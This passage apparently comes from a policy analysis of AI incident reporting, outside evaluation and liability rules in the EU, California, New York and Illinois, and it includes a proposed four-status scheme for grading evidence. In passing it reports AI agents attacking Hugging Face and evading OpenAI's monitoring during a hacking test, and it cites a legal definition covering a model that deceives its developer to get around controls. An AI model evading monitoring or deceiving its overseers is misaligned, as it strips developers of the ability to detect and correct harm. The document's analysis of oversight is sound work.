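The code also requires signatories to monitor their models after release. For this monitoring, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the models, including the chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to sue evaluators who follow the agreed rules.

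Deadlines for the first report of a serious incident depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment

The company must analyse the causes in a final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It therefore has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI had in its account of the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Those powers are closer to the NTSB's than any in the American state laws, but the Commission has to choose to use them.

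### The EU's product liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier generally stays under the 1985 rules, though a big enough update could bring it under the new ones.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. Courts can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for evidence such as long logs. The company can ask the court to order disclosure from the claimant in the same way.

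This partly solves the catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. The chatbot's user could make a plausible claim with a saved conversation and a hospital record, without first having to show that the company's files were essential to the case.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Recommending a double dose in answer to an ordinary question might well count as an obvious malfunction.

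Some cases are so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving the claim even after the company has disclosed its evidence. In those cases, if the claimant shows that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, the court must presume that it is so. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, most obviously with a preserved copy of the August model. The directive therefore gives companies a financial reason to keep snapshots but doesn't require them to.

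### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of very large models and puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by reporting that. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill.

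Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline.

A shorter deadline gives the state earlier but less complete information. Three days after a company discovers a break-in, it may not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and went public on 21 July, which would have met either deadline. Its report at that point couldn't have included most of what METR and Redwood Research later found.

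The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk (broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. One person's overdose wouldn't count. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded OpenAI's monitoring during a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that test was designed to elicit evasion.

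California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries each year. Outsiders could therefore count the incidents but couldn't check any of them.

Illinois lawmakers went further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. These audits will be stronger evidence than the developer's own statement only if "independent" is defined strictly. An auditor with no shares in the company and no former colleagues there could still depend on it for next year's contract, a case that Srivastava's independence scale leaves out.

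The scope of an audit matters just as much, because checking whether a company followed its published safety framework is different from testing whether its model is dangerous. If the health chatbot company's framework called for a monitor that couldn't read misspelled brand names, an honest auditor could still find that the company had fully complied.

| Regime | Who must comply | Is an outside evaluator required? | What the developer can supply itself |
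|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | Yes, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Its own tests, monitoring and incident reports |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No | Any evidence, but a court can order it to disclose more |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No, but large developers must disclose how far they used one | Risk assessments, framework and incident reports |
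| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | No | Framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, an annual audit from 2028 | The evidence the auditor examines |

The company behind the health chatbot probably built it on someone else's model. If so, the liability directive is the only one of these five that would apply directly to the company, and only if it sold the chatbot in Europe.

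### Four possible verdicts on a claim

None of these laws gives regulators common terms for describing what the evidence shows. Srivastava proposes giving every important claim about a system exactly one of four statuses. The table applies these statuses to the health chatbot, for which the company has promised that no more than 1 in 1,000 dosing answers will give dangerous advice.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
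|---|---|---|
| Supported | Adequate evidence backs the claim, but only for the stated users, versions, dates and conditions | 3,000 randomly chosen questions from real users, with no dangerous answers |
| Refuted | Evidence shows a violation | 30 dangerous answers to 1,000 such questions |
| Unresolved | The evidence is too thin, too uncertain or not independent enough | 520 such questions, with no dangerous answers |
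| Not applicable | A written justification, open to review, explains why the claim doesn't matter here | A claim about injections, for a chatbot that covers only tablets |

The 520 clean answers rule out only rates above about 1 in 174, so they leave the claim unresolved. The company can't support the claim by relaxing its limit to 1 in 150 after seeing the result.

Srivastava also separates the test result, the status of the claim and the decision to deploy. A manager may allow an exception, with a stated reason and an expiry date, and run the chatbot for another month, but the claim remains unresolved. The published summaries that state laws require could easily fail to distinguish the three, because a company that has already released a model has a strong incentive to describe its evidence as sufficient.

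A court must reach a decision even when the evidence is evenly balanced, so in an ordinary civil case the side with the burden of proof, usually the injured person, loses. Under Srivastava's rules, the same evidence would count against the company, because it may not fully deploy a system while a claim about severe harm is unresolved. Both defaults make sense, since a court decides whether a company should pay for something that has already happened, while a regulator can still prevent the harm. The liability directive's presumptions move European courts some way towards counting unresolved evidence against the company.

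Companies, like regulators, can misuse these labels. A company could use "Supported" in an advertisement and leave out the users, versions and dates that limit it. Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

### Gaps in every regime

None of the regimes covered here sets an acceptable failure rate or a minimum number of trials. That is partly reasonable, since a single figure couldn't suit both a chatbot's dosing errors and a model's ability to help make a weapon. But lawmakers could require a company to state its own acceptable failure rate in advance and publish the upper bound on that rate that its tests support.

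They also don't make companies disclose how many tests they ran. The EU code comes closest. It requires a signatory's report to the regulator to include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from showing only its best examples, but five will often miss an uncommon failure. If one answer in ten was bad, five examples would include a bad one only about 41 percent of the time. The examples also don't cover any evaluation the company left out of the report.

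An outside evaluator who uses the developer's test harness and questions can also satisfy a requirement for outside evaluation while repeating the developer's mistakes. A regulator could easily fix this by requiring evaluators to list what they borrowed from the developer.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. Srivastava grades them by the evidence that they work, from L0 (the safeguard exists) through L1 (someone has reviewed its design) and L2 (tests show that it meets a limit set in advance) to L3 (an independent party has verified those tests). A filter that a company describes in detail in a published framework, and that an auditor confirms is switched on, would still reach only L0 if nobody has reviewed its design or tested it. Because nothing requires companies to use a common grading, readers can't easily tell that filter from one outsiders have spent weeks trying to break.

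The laws also give little guidance on how long a result stays valid after the system changes. The EU code requires signatories to update their reports, at least every six months for their most capable models. Srivastava proposes a more precise rule, in which each piece of evidence lists the parts of the system it depends on and the size of a change determines whether the evidence must be replaced or only reviewed. A major change to the model would invalidate a test that depends critically on it, and the claim would return to unresolved until someone reran the test. A small patch would only require someone to review whether the evidence still holds.

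The health chatbot's engineers update it every other day, though, and each update may be small enough to count as a patch. After three months the chatbot could be quite different from the one that passed the test, even if no single change triggered a retest. Srivastava admits that the scheme doesn't account for this and leaves each company to set its own limit on accumulated changes.
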